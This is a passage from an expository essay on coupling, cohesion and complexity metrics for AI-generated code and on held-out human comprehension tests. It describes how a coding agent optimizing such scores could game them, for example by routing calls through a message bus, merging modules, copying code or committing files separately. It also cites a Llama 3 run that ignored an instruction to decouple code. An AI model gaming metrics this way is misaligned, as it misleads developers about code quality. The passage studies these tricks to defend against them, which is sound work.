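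Real programs with similar local counts can differ just as much in their dependency structure. Baldwin and colleagues compared an early version of the Mozilla browser suite with a large commercial system. The two scored similarly on Chidamber and Kemerer's coupling metric, with 5.39 for Mozilla and 4.86 for the commercial system. But a single cyclic group contained 33% of Mozilla's files, while the largest such group in the commercial system contained 3.5%. A change to any of the 561 files in Mozilla's group could in principle affect 1,009 files, about 60% of the system. Tidying the code inside individual functions would not have changed that, which is a good reason to look at dependency structure.

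However, the measure counts possible effects, so a file that imports another to read one constant is weighted the same as a file that depends on every detail of the other's behaviour.

### Routing calls through a message bus

Suppose A is the checkout page, B is the module that calculates delivery fees, and C is the module that holds the rates. An agent that has to lower the propagation cost can add a message bus, which lets modules send requests without naming the module that handles them.

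```python
# checkout.py before
from fees import fee
total = order.price + fee(order)

# checkout.py after
import bus
total = order.price + bus.ask("fee", order)
```

If the fees module also requests rates through the bus, and the rates module registers there to handle those requests, all three modules import only the bus. Each reaches itself and the bus, and the bus reaches only itself. That fills 7 of 16 cells, so the propagation cost falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

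Checkout relies on the fees module equally in both versions. If someone changes that module to return cents instead of dollars, customers pay a hundred times the proper charge in either one. In the first version, a programmer could have found checkout.py by using the editor to list every use of fee(order), but in the second, the only connection is the string "fee".

The apparent improvement grows with the number of modules. A chain of n modules has a propagation cost of (n + 1)/(2n), while the same modules connected through a bus have a propagation cost of (2n + 1)/(n + 1)².

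| Modules, without the bus | Chain | Around a bus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

A bus can also remove a real dependency. A warehouse module that publishes an event when an order ships works the same whether or not other modules respond by sending an email or updating a chart. Checkout, by contrast, can't compute a total until some module returns the fee. The import graph looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to check whether the sender needs a response.

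### Other ways to improve the numbers

A service locator is an object that hands out other objects by name. If checkout calls `services.get("fees").price(order)`, a tool records a dependency on the locator and may miss the one on the fees module. Dependency injection makes dependencies more visible. A class receives the objects it needs from outside, usually when the program creates an instance of it, so it doesn't have to choose a particular implementation, but its constructor still lists what it needs. If a class uses a locator instead, a reader has to search its method bodies to find out what it needs.

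Modules can also pass data through a shared dictionary. The fees module stores its result under `context["fee"]`, and checkout reads it from there. Neither file needs to import the other, but the program works only if the fees module runs first and both files use the same key.

Copying code also lowers the dependency count, because a module that repeats logic doesn't have to depend on the module that already contains it. In Doernenburg's experiment with GitLab support, the agent overlooked existing functions for constructing URLs and reproduced their logic in several places, often without the option to override the base address for testing. Anyone who later changes how the application builds URLs has to find every copy.

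Merging modules turns dependencies between files into dependencies within a file, which these tools don't count. In a system of ten modules, where three form a cycle and seven stand alone, the propagation cost is (9 + 7)/100, or 0.16. Putting the three into one file leaves eight modules that each reach only themselves, so the cost falls to 0.125 and the cycle no longer appears in the report. A model may merge modules even when it isn't optimizing a score. *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) describes one run in which Llama 3 did not follow an instruction to decouple the code and collapsed a layered design into a single script. Llama 3's programs also tended to have a high maintainability index, mostly because they were short.

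Propagation cost can fall without any change to the existing code. Adding three empty files to the chain of A, B and C lowers it from 6/9 (about 0.67) to 9/36 (0.25). An agent is unlikely to add empty files, but any growth in loosely connected code lowers the average in a similar way.

Cohesion scores are even easier to improve. If the Customer class gets a fifth method that copies all its fields into a dictionary, that method shares a field with each of the other four. Six pairs of methods now share a field and four don't, so LCOM drops from 2 to 0, although the address and the email are as unrelated as before. Splitting a class into single-method classes also brings LCOM to 0, even when the methods belong together, because a class with one method has no pairs.

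Teams that measure coupling along with cohesion can catch some of this, since one-method classes that need each other's data raise CBO. But exchanging the data through a shared dictionary can avoid the increase.

At least one code generator already restructures its output to improve such scores. *Repo0* (2026) assigns requirements to components and then revises the components over several rounds. It defines the coupling of two components as the number of sub-requirements they share, divided by the total number covered by either. If one component covers three sub-requirements, the other covers two, and they share one, their coupling is 1/4. Two components that share no sub-requirements score 0, even if one calls the other many times. Repo0 adds two criteria because its cohesion and coupling scores alone could mishandle duplicated responsibilities and legitimate links, such as those between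 layers.

### Files that change together

Version history offers a way to find dependencies that leave no import. Co-change means that the same commits tend to modify the same files. For two files F and G, a tool can compute

co-change from F to G = commits that change both F and G / commits that change F

If 20 commits changed fees.py and 16 of them also changed checkout.py, the co-change rate is 80%, whether the two files are connected through an import, a message bus or a dictionary. The rate also reveals copied URL logic if people remember to update the copies together.

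Böckeler relies on an informal version of this. She usually first notices that an AI-generated codebase is becoming hard to maintain when small adjustments affect more and more files. In her dashboard, changing how users specify a date range required edits to over 40 files, because the code passed the chat space and dates separately at every level.

However, co-change data arrives late. When an agent has just written a module, there are no later commits to examine, and a dependency doesn't show up in the commit history until somebody changes one side of it. A team would learn that the message bus was a bad idea only after months of editing fees.py and checkout.py together.

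The data is also noisy. A commit that reformats 40 files adds 780 pairs of files that changed together, the same number as 780 commits of two files each. A tool could ignore large commits, but it would then also discard Böckeler's date-range change. Other history-based methods also produce false alarms. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a study that used simple heuristics on version history to find likely violations of the intended architecture, with a precision of about 54% to 63% on three systems.

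Co-change would not be a safe target either, because an agent could bring it to zero by committing each file separately. A team could counter this by grouping commits by task, as long as the agent doesn't also decide where each task begins and ends.

### Rules about who may depend on whom

A team can forbid particular dependencies instead of scoring the whole dependency graph. About halfway through building her dashboard, Böckeler worked with the agent to divide the backend into layers. Routes, which receive requests, could use services. Services could use clients, which fetch data from outside, and domain code, which does the calculations. A tool called dependency-cruiser then reported any import in the wrong direction, such as from a client to a service. Its error message included an explanation of the layers.

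The agent broke the rules a few times and corrected itself after each report. The rules also helped it clean up folders that were already disorganized. Böckeler found them a useful replacement for written instructions describing the structure. But the agent sometimes created new folders outside the structure, where no layer rule applied, so she had to add a rule that every new file belong to an existing folder.

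Such a rule gives an agent less reason to distort the code than a score does. It forbids one kind of import, and once the agent complies, it gains nothing by removing others. The rule also records a design decision, which a count of imports can't do. But Böckeler notes that these tools can check only what imports, file names and folders express. A client that obtained a service from a locator would pass the check.

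Written rules without a checker are less dependable. Ghimire and Damian examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, and converted 184 dependency rules from 115 open-source projects into automatic checks. They confirmed that 33 of the rules (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. The offending code was usually older than the instruction file. One project told agents not to import a certain JSON library in business code, which already imported it in 107 places. Many such rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants, and an agent that reads both the rule and the code gets contradictory guidance.

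New violations were rare. Ghimire and Damian confirmed them in 5 of 1,728 commits with signs of agent involvement (0.29%) and in 9 of 5,752 others (0.16%). With 14 cases in total, the difference could easily be due to chance. The counts also depend on an import checker that missed violations in 5 of 40 sampled rules it had reported as intact.

People can also evade architecture checks. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which teams had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later, and architects often changed the model of the intended design instead of the code.

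### Coupling counts compared with reading the code

Böckeler also tested whether an agent could judge a design from coupling data. She had an agent write a tool that counted each file's incoming and outgoing imports and calls, then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to report on the dashboard's modularity from those counts. She called the findings "quite lackluster".

One supposed problem was a factory, a component that creates and connects the others, which Böckeler had added on purpose as a lightweight form of dependency injection. The model also flagged a data schema shared by the frontend and backend, a common way to make sure that both use the same format. Both files had many connections because they were meant to connect other parts of the program. The only finding that interested her somewhat was an index file that exposed everything in the domain folder to the rest of the program.

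She then had the same model read the code itself, using Vlad Khononov's prompts for modularity reviews. The review found three almost identical backend routes, so any change to error handling would have to be made by hand three times. It also found a page that called the backend in its own way instead of using the method two earlier pages shared, and authentication code inside the factory, where somebody adding a route could miss it. The review mentioned the factory and the shared schema again, but this time noted that they served a purpose.

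Reading the code did better in this comparison, but the two analyses also used different prompts. Böckeler gave the first analysis hardly any guidance on what good modularity looks like, and she suggests that the better prompts may explain part of the improvement. When she repeated the code review with access to the coupling data, the data mostly confirmed the model's findings and added nothing new. The repeat review did find another problem that the original had missed, so a single review is not exhaustive.

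A reviewing model is also an LLM judge, and a generator that learned to satisfy it might exploit its preferences, as with the comments and long names in Moon and colleagues' study. Böckeler used the review to find refactorings and did not reward an agent for a good verdict. She sees a more modest use for the counts in alerting a reviewer when an agent changes a file with ten or more callers.

### Coupling in repositories where agents work

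If coding agents routinely damaged the structure of software, the damage should show up in the dependency graphs of projects that adopt them. Larsen and Moghaddam looked for it in 151 open-source Java repositories, 74 with visible signs of agent use and 77 similar ones without. They followed each repository for 13 months and counted architectural smells, meaning dependency cycles, modules that depend on less stable ones, hubs with many incoming and outgoing dependencies, and oversized packages.

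The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% after adoption, but only because the amount of code grew by 12.8%. The total number of smells hardly changed, with an estimated increase of 1.1%. Adding files lowers propagation cost in a similar way. Fan-out and instability did not change significantly.

The estimate for the total is compatible with anything from an 8% fall to an 11% rise. The total consists almost entirely of cycles, with an average of 333 per snapshot compared with fewer than 10 of any other smell. Dependencies on less stable modules rose by 5.8%, but the increase was not significant after a correction for testing four kinds of smell. Larsen and Moghaddam followed the projects for only six months after adoption, and all the projects already had an established structure.

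He et al. found higher complexity and more warnings after projects adopted Cursor. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. Alternatively, the dependency graph may miss part of the damage. None of the four smells would capture Böckeler's inconsistent backend calls or the empty string that Doernenburg's agent used to mean "no token".

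Other work is less reassuring about code that models write from scratch. According to *Microskill Architecture* (2026), a study by Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models produce more sophisticated code, but also more of it and with tighter coupling. *Microskill Architecture* also warns that generated code can spread functions and classes over separate files and still be "modular in name only". The paper proposes a new framework, which is easier to justify if the problem is serious.

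*The Code of Theseus* (2026) judges structure by comparison with an original rather than by an absolute score. It has agents rebuild existing Python libraries from documents and checks whether they group the same code together as the original developers did, regardless of module names. An agent can't satisfy this measure simply by adding a bus or merging everything. But the comparison requires an original, and it would penalise a design that improved on it.

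### Size and maintenance effort

Evidence that coupling metrics predict problems in code goes back to the 1990s. In *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators*, Basili, Briand and Melo (1995) tested Chidamber and Kemerer's measures as predictors of fault-prone classes. They said their work complemented an earlier study of how often classes changed during maintenance. Baldwin and colleagues cite later research in which more tightly coupled components changed more often and had more defects.

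Class size complicates these results. Suppose every 100 lines of code contain one fault and use two other classes. A class of 1,000 lines then has ten faults and a coupling of 20, while a class of 100 lines has one fault and a coupling of 2. Coupling predicts the faults perfectly, but a programmer who reduced it without shortening the class would prevent none of them. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (2000), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on The Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, pointed out that earlier validations had not controlled for size. They showed that size had a strong confounding effect and questioned those studies' conclusions.

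Controlling for size could also hide a real effect. If tight coupling makes it hard to move code out of a class, the class will grow, and a statistical model that holds size constant will underestimate the harm from coupling.

Faults and change counts are only indirect evidence about clarity. In *How Artifact-Based and Authority-Based Coordination Affect Propagation Costs*, Zaggl (2025) assumes that architectures with low propagation costs demand little effort from developers, then studies how projects achieve them. The assumption is plausible for software that people designed without trying to lower propagation costs. Little research seems to measure comprehension or maintenance effort directly while controlling for size. The coffee-machine experiment gives some reason for caution, since junior consultants did worse with the design that experts preferred. Finding out whether the message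 bus made delivery charges easier to change would require giving programmers both versions and timing them.

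## The case for testing readers with held-out checks

People who favour testing readers want teams to run that kind of experiment regularly. A team would measure understanding directly by asking programmers questions about the code, and would keep the questions and answers away from the generator. An agent can lower a complexity count by moving branches into fees.yaml, but that won't help a programmer who has to say what the Ohio parcel costs. Kadam similarly recommends that researchers report a technique's gains on measures independent of the signal it uses. Of the 628 studies in that review, only 70 measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they targeted.

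### What to ask readers

Four kinds of comprehension check suit generated code. For fee(order), they could look like this.

| Check | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | What does a 25 kg express parcel to Ohio cost? | Compare with what the program returns |
| Locate a fault | Somebody changed one line, and some parcels now get the wrong charge. Which line? | Count faults found and false alarms |
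| Explain a branch | Why does express delivery make no difference to a heavy US parcel? | Grade against a rubric |
| Make a small change | Charge 25 for express parcels to Canada | Run tests the reader hasn't seen |

The team can time each check and ask readers how sure they are, so every check can yield accuracy, time and confidence.

Asking readers to predict code's output is the best-supported measure of how hard it is to understand. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five professional engineers to rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. The engineers revised their rankings over three rounds as they read each other's anonymous arguments. Then 44 computer science students worked through the same methods, and the researchers correlated 14 measures of the students' performance with the engineers' average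 ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Correlation with experts' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict an output | 0.86 |
| Same, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 |
| Students' rating of the method's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Accuracy on a question about syntax | −0.37 |

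One of the syntax questions was whether a certain constant appeared in a condition. A reader can answer that by scanning the text, much as a linter does, so a team should avoid questions such as "How many branches does this function have?"

With only eight methods, most of the 14 correlations were not statistically significant, though the five highest were. The study also used expert opinion as its standard, so it shows which measures match experienced engineers' judgments of difficulty. Recording only time would be risky for code that may only look simple, because someone who reads the first matching line in fees.yaml as a default might wrongly answer "10" within seconds. A team should record both whether the answer was right and how long it took.

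Testing whether readers can locate faults takes more preparation. The experimenter plants small errors, such as a negated condition or a number that is off by one, and gives the reader a description of the intended behaviour. Varying the number of errors helps, because a reader who knows there are four can stop after the fourth. Explanations are the hardest to score. When two members of Arvan's team independently graded students' summaries from 1 to 5, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

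Asking readers to change the code is the closest check to maintenance work, but they have to do it without an AI assistant. Otherwise, they could finish quickly because the code is clear or because the assistant is capable. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants using GitHub Copilot finished a programming task in about half the time but understood the codebase no better. Banning assistants does make the test less like ordinary work, since many programmers now use them all day.

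Researchers can also combine several kinds of question. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) followed each piece of code with four multiple-choice questions, on maintenance, summarization, mental execution and structure. Participants could still see the code but had only two to three minutes for the questions, so they had to do most of their reading beforehand.

Confidence matters because people often think they understand code when they don't. In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 444 evaluations of Java snippets that Scalabrino and colleagues had collected from students and professional developers. Participants claimed to understand the snippet in 69.5% of cases but answered at least half the questions correctly in only 50.2%. A confident wrong answer is arguably worse than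 admitting confusion, because a confident programmer goes ahead and edits the code.

### Experiments with AI-written code

The largest relevant experiment found no clear effect of AI assistance on later maintenance. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to extend one of these solutions without AI. Completion times and code quality did not differ significantly between participants who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended code written without AI. In a further statistical analysis, any benefit from the assistants was small at most and highly uncertain.

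This study is a good model for a held-out check because the people who wrote the first solutions were not optimizing for the newcomers' speed. However, it took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and developers had worked on the AI-assisted solutions themselves. The result may not apply to code that an agent writes alone, and it provides little evidence about code that a generator has revised to meet a complexity limit.

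Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied how well people understood code they had just produced. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and developers, solved one Java task by hand and another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. They then searched for planted faults in their own two programs and in a finished solution to the third task.

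| Code | Faults found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The differences in time per fault were statistically significant, but they probably reflect familiarity more than the clarity of the code. Participants attributed 59% of the faults they found in self-written code to remembering the original, compared with 34% for code produced with the model. The unseen programs also contained five faults instead of four. A team that tests readers should exclude anyone who prompted for the code or reviewed it. Self-ratings would have missed much of the gap, since 18 of the 33 participants who gave ratings said they understood both of their programs equally well.

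### A held-out protocol

A team can use the following procedure to test whether a complexity limit of 10 in its agent's linter makes the code clearer.

The team first draws a random sample of recent tasks, perhaps 40, and has the agent complete each one twice, once with the limit and once without. The agent must not choose the tasks. The team should keep each version in its full repository so that readers can open other files. Arvan and colleagues used self-contained methods of 18 to 22 lines, which suit a comparison of measures but would not show how much harder the code is to read when logic moves into a configuration file.

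Somebody who has seen neither version then writes the questions from the specification, because questions written from the code can favour one version by accident. "What does `us_fee` return for a heavy parcel?" makes sense only if the agent split the function by country, and its wording points the reader to the relevant code. "What does a 25 kg express parcel to Ohio cost?" can be answered from either version. The team runs both programs on the inputs in the questions and sets aside any task where either gives the wrong result, so that it doesn't confuse bugs with unclear code. It should also report how many tasks it excluded because of errors in each version, in case the limit causes bugs.

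Next, the team assigns readers at random and doesn't tell them which version they have. Each reader sees only one version of any task, and the order of tasks varies, since Arvan's students got faster as the session went on. The readers should include junior programmers if junior programmers will maintain the code.

Readers shouldn't know where the code came from. In an experiment with 32 software practitioners, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) labelled some passages of human-written Python as the output of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label. They looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex passages. A team that told readers which version came from an AI could mistake that extra attention for a difference in clarity. People who grade written explanations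 shouldn't know the source either.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. In *GazeCopilot* (2025), people answered questions more accurately about code refactored by an eye-tracking-guided version of Copilot than about the original messy code, which is an easy baseline to beat. To judge the complexity limit, the team needs output from the same agent on the same tasks without the limit. The team should also decide in advance whether accuracy, time or confidence is the measure that counts, or it may report whichever happened to improve.

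After the round, the team retires the questions. It can show them to developers, who may learn a lot from the wrong answers, but it shouldn't use them to score the agent again. Otherwise somebody will eventually put one in a prompt as an example, and the agent will write a docstring that answers it directly, such as by giving the price of a 25 kg express parcel to Ohio.

### Sample size and cost

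To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers. For a rise from 70% to 80%, that is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. Small improvements require far more.

| Rise in correct answers | Answers per version |
|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% to 80% | 290 |
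| 70% to 85% | 120 |
| 70% to 90% | 60 |

Answers from one person are not independent, because good readers tend to get everything right. If each reader answers eight questions about only one version, and answers from the same reader have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many answers, or about 490 per version. It can avoid much of this increase by giving each reader four tasks with the limit and four without, so that a good reader raises both scores. Answers about the same task are also correlated, and the team would learn little about the rest of the codebase from 290 answers about a single function.

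With 40 tasks and 73 readers who answer eight questions each, the team collects 584 answers. At five minutes per answer, including reading the code, the readers need about 49 hours. Writing 40 questions at half an hour each takes another 20. If an hour costs $100, the round costs about $7,000. Researchers often pay much less. For example, Arvan's students got food and a chance to win one of two $50 gift cards.

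Change tasks take longer. Participants in *Faster but Not Wiser* took about 21 minutes to complete one without Copilot, and at that rate 584 tasks would take over 200 hours.

Such tests are therefore too slow and expensive to run on every change an agent makes. A team could use them a few times a year to evaluate a prompt, a model or a linter limit, and then apply the result to thousands of changes. The result becomes less reliable as the agent and codebase change.

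### Rotating the metrics

An easier way to discourage overfitting is to pick a measure at random from a pool each round. Suppose a team has four scores and rewards a generator on one of them each time. A trick that raises one score by 12 points and leaves the others unchanged raises the reward in only a quarter of the rounds, for an average gain of 3 points. To gain more, the generator has to find tricks for the other scores or improve the code.

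The generator could also find a trick that works on all the scores. A change that raises every score by 4 points beats the 12-point trick under rotation, although it would lose to that trick under a fixed score. A generator trained on randomly chosen scores learns to maximize their average, which is again a single metric. Keeping secret which score is in use doesn't prevent this if the generator has access to the whole pool or receives rewards from all of it over time.

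Rotation also fails when all the scores miss the same problem. None of function length, cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and the maintainability index covers YAML, so moving the delivery rules into fees.yaml could improve all four. Splitting fee(order) by country also improved them. A better pool would include measures that fail for different reasons, such as a complexity score, a count of the places a reader must open, and a change task. Comprehension checks need similar variety, because if every question concerns one function, rotating the questions will not detect tangled dependencies.

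The team also loses a consistent record of scores over time, since this month's score may be higher only because the team drew an easier measure. It can still compare two versions of the code within the same round.

### How repeated reports leak a hidden measure

A team can overfit to hidden questions even if the generator never sees them. Suppose developers try 20 equally good prompts, and with each one readers would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. With 290 answers per prompt, each result has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 75% on average. If the developers adopt that prompt and report a five-point improvement, the improvement is due to chance.

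The problem gets worse when each report influences the next attempt. If the developers see that scores rose after they asked for worked examples in docstrings, they will ask for more. The examples may help readers in general, or they may happen to match the hidden questions. After enough rounds, the prompt contains information about those questions that nobody deliberately put there.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout, in 2015. Their procedure keeps one set of data open and another hidden. When an analyst asks for a result, the procedure computes it on both sets. If the values differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the value from the open set, and the analyst learns almost nothing new about the hidden one. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden value with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. Once the budget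 runs out, the analyst needs new hidden data.

For comprehension checks, the developers would work with the open questions and an independent colleague would keep the hidden ones. If readers of the agent's code got 82% of the open questions right and 80% of the hidden ones, the colleague would report 82%. If they got 82% and 65%, the colleague would report something like 66%, and the developers would know that they had tuned the prompt to the open questions.

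The method works best with large datasets. With 290 answers in each set, two equally difficult sets would differ by more than seven points about one time in twenty by chance. The threshold would have to be at least that large, so modest overfitting would go unnoticed. A small team would do better to limit the number of reports, state in each only whether a version beat the baseline by a margin fixed in advance, and write new questions for important decisions.

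### Language models as substitute readers

Most of these difficulties would disappear if a language model could take the tests. It could answer 584 questions in minutes for very little money, so a team could afford new questions every day. Unlike an LLM judge, which rates code, this substitute reader would answer questions about it. The substitute is useful only if the code that is hard for people is also hard for the model.

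Some evidence suggests that models have trouble predicting the same code that confuses programmers. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, recorded programmers' brain activity as they read clean and confusing code and compared it with a model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts each piece of text. Perplexity tended to jump where the brain signals indicated confusion, and larger jumps went with stronger signals. A team could use these jumps to find passages worth showing to people.

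Tests with actual comprehension questions are less encouraging. Rong and colleagues gave nine models the same multiple-choice questions that Scalabrino's participants had answered. The chance that a model scored higher on a snippet people understood than on one they didn't ranged from 47% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

Rong and colleagues report that models' judgments of whether code is understandable align partially with readers in general and strongly with professionals. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of understood snippets that a model identifies with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. GPT-4o's F1 was 60% for undergraduates and 87% for professionals. A rule that called every snippet understandable would have scored about 59% for undergraduates and 86% for professionals, who understood more of the snippets. In another of their tests, which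 compared models' summaries with a reference summary, several models scored exactly the same as that rule.

The models' summaries gave some signal about which snippets professionals understood. At each model's best setting, they separated understood from misunderstood snippets in 59% to 71% of comparisons. Telling a model to answer as a bachelor's student or a senior engineer did not reliably bring its results closer to that group's.

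Models can also understand code that people don't. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared how well seven small models and 50 undergraduates predicted the output of short functions that obfuscation tools had made harder to read. The table shows the accuracy of the best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Code | Students | Best model |
|---|---|---|
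| Original | 40% | 64% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% |
| Meaningless names and scrambled control flow | 31% | 56% |

The model scored higher on the most obscure code than the students did on the original. Today's leading models are far more capable and might get nearly every question right in any version, in which case their accuracy would not show which version is clearer. Misleading names also lowered the model's accuracy by twelve percentage points, but the students' by only two.

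Le and colleagues found that the four models trained to reason step by step tended to fail on the same tasks as people, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. The three other models showed almost no correlation. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but got no more than 6% of the answers right at any level of difficulty, so a model's ability is a poor guide to its value as a substitute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also suggests that models have difficulties of their own. Traditional software metrics hardly predicted which programs a model would understand, whereas predictors trained on the models' behaviour did much better.

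A substitute reader may also share the generator's habits. If a model often replaces branches with chains of small functions, a reader from the same family has probably seen that pattern many times and can follow it easily, while a new colleague can't. Neither Rong and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested models on code the models had written themselves, so the size of this effect is unknown. Choosing a reader from another company may help, but companies train their models on much of the same public code.

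A team that wants to use a model in place of human readers should first check it on a round that people have already completed. The model and the people should score higher on the same version of the code, which matters more than whether they agree on single snippets. If people got 80% right without the complexity limit and 70% with it, a model that scored 97% on both would be no use, because it would miss the drop. The team would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the generator, because a new generator may write code that is obscure in a different way. It should also keep the model's answers out of the reward. A generator trained to make a model answer correctly could learn to write code that suits that model, and the team would need human readers again to find out whether people could follow it.

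## How well the metrics track comprehension before anyone optimizes them

If a metric such as complexity is a poor guide to clarity before any generator optimizes it, optimizing it will do little to make code clearer, whether or not Goodhart's law applies. Researchers have tested metrics by giving people ordinary code, measuring how well they understood or liked it, and comparing the results with the metrics.

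### A test of 121 metrics

The best-known study found no metric that tracked comprehension. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Simone Scalabrino and colleagues asked 46 participants to understand eight code snippets each. They recorded whether participants thought they had understood each snippet, how well they actually had, and how long they took. They then enlarged the study twice, first to 396 evaluations of 50 Java snippets by 57 developers, in the dataset *On Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. The last version has 444 evaluations by 63 developers, according to its abstract, which appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Three Papers on Readability* (2021).

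The 121 metrics covered the code (for example, its length and cyclomatic complexity), its documentation, and the developer's background and experience. None of them captured understandability, not even those that people assume measure readability or complexity. Scalabrino and colleagues called this "a bold negative result". Models that combined several metrics did somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use. Another team later reanalyzed the data with different statistical methods and found a small but significant correlation between features of the code and understandability.

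These two findings are compatible because a metric computed from code gives the same value for every reader, while readers differ widely. Suppose the choice of snippet accounts for 20% of the variation in people's results, and the rest comes from the reader and from chance. Even a perfect measure of a snippet's average difficulty would have a correlation of only √0.2, or about 0.45, with individual results. A metric with a correlation of 0.3 with average difficulty would have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.13, with individual results.

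With the study's 50 snippets, a useless metric can easily reach a correlation of almost 0.3 with the average results by chance. The study therefore makes it unlikely that any of the 121 metrics could replace testing with human readers, but it could have missed a modest correlation.

### Reading time and correct answers

Cognitive complexity has better support. In its own early evaluation of 22 open-source projects, SonarSource counted developers as accepting the metric if they fixed code that its tool had flagged for a high score. The acceptance rate was 77%, but developers may have fixed the code only because the tool flagged it.

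In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) searched for comprehension experiments with available data and found ten, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets. They calculated the cognitive complexity of each snippet, correlated it with the results of each experiment, and pooled the correlations. People took longer over code with a higher score and rated it as harder to understand. Results were mixed for the correctness of their answers and for physiological measures such as brain activity.

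SonarSource published cognitive complexity in 2017, and the meta-analysis's literature search ended in July 2019, so hardly any of the programmers who wrote the snippets can have been trying to lower the metric. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence of how well cognitive complexity tracks comprehension before anyone optimizes it.

Whether a metric predicts correct answers may depend on the kind of question. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study of exam answers from an introductory Java course, in which cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated significantly with students' success at working out a program's output by hand. Neither metric correlated significantly with success at explaining in plain English what a program did. A plausible reason is that each branch adds a step to trace, but a reader can trace every step correctly without seeing the program's purpose. However,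 the programs were no longer than one or two methods.

Other experiments are less favourable to the older metrics. One experiment with graduate students found no correlation between software measures and either correctness or response time in maintenance tasks. In a small brain-imaging study, higher Halstead measures were associated with more concentration, but higher cyclomatic complexity was associated with less.

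Predicting reading time is useful in itself. In the experiment by Arvan and colleagues, the time students needed to predict an output matched experienced engineers' ranking of difficulty more closely than any other measure did. But a score that predicts time and not correctness is little help in finding code that reviewers will misunderstand, even if a team can use it to find code that will slow them down.

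### Confounding by size

Function length can confound complexity metrics in the same way as class size confounds coupling, because longer code usually has more branches, a higher Halstead volume and a lower maintainability index. To separate the effects of size and complexity, researchers can compute a partial correlation,

(r_cd − r_cs × r_ds) / √((1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_ds²))

where c is complexity, d the number of defects and s size, and each r is the ordinary correlation between two of them. The result estimates whether more complex functions still have more defects when size is held constant.

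In *What is the Difference Between Me and You*, the largest study to do this, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took human-written Python, Java and C functions from more than 34,000 GitHub repositories. They had three families of language models write each function from its docstring, which produced 787,562 sets of human and AI versions, and counted the defects that linters reported. For the human-written Java code, the correlations with the number of defects were as follows.

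| Metric | Before adjustment | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Nesting depth | about 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | about 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The number of lines alone had a correlation of 0.55 with defects. The fall from 0.49 to 0.13 for cyclomatic complexity is what the formula gives if complexity and length have a correlation of about 0.76 with each other:

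(0.49 − 0.76 × 0.55) / √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.55²)) ≈ 0.13

Even 0.13 may overstate how well complexity predicts defects, because some of the defects are themselves reports of high complexity. The Java linter has rules against high cyclomatic and cognitive complexity, and these two rules produced 28,500 of the 202,129 defects in the human code.

The models' functions had about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones, so they scored better on the maintainability index. Improta and colleagues attribute the better scores to compactness, not better engineering. In DeepSeek-Coder's Python code, a better index correlated with more warnings about the design of functions and classes (0.49 after adjusting for size). This model tended to produce simple class-like scaffolding and unused structures. The difference in length may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Python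 functions almost as long as the human ones on a harder subset of the tasks.

Improta and colleagues measured linter findings and did not test readers' comprehension. Their result is still relevant to the experiments that did, because longer snippets have more branches and take longer to read, which could produce some of the correlation between cognitive complexity and time. Holding size constant is a harsh test, since length itself makes code harder to read. But if a complexity score works mainly by identifying long functions, a team could get much the same benefit by counting lines.

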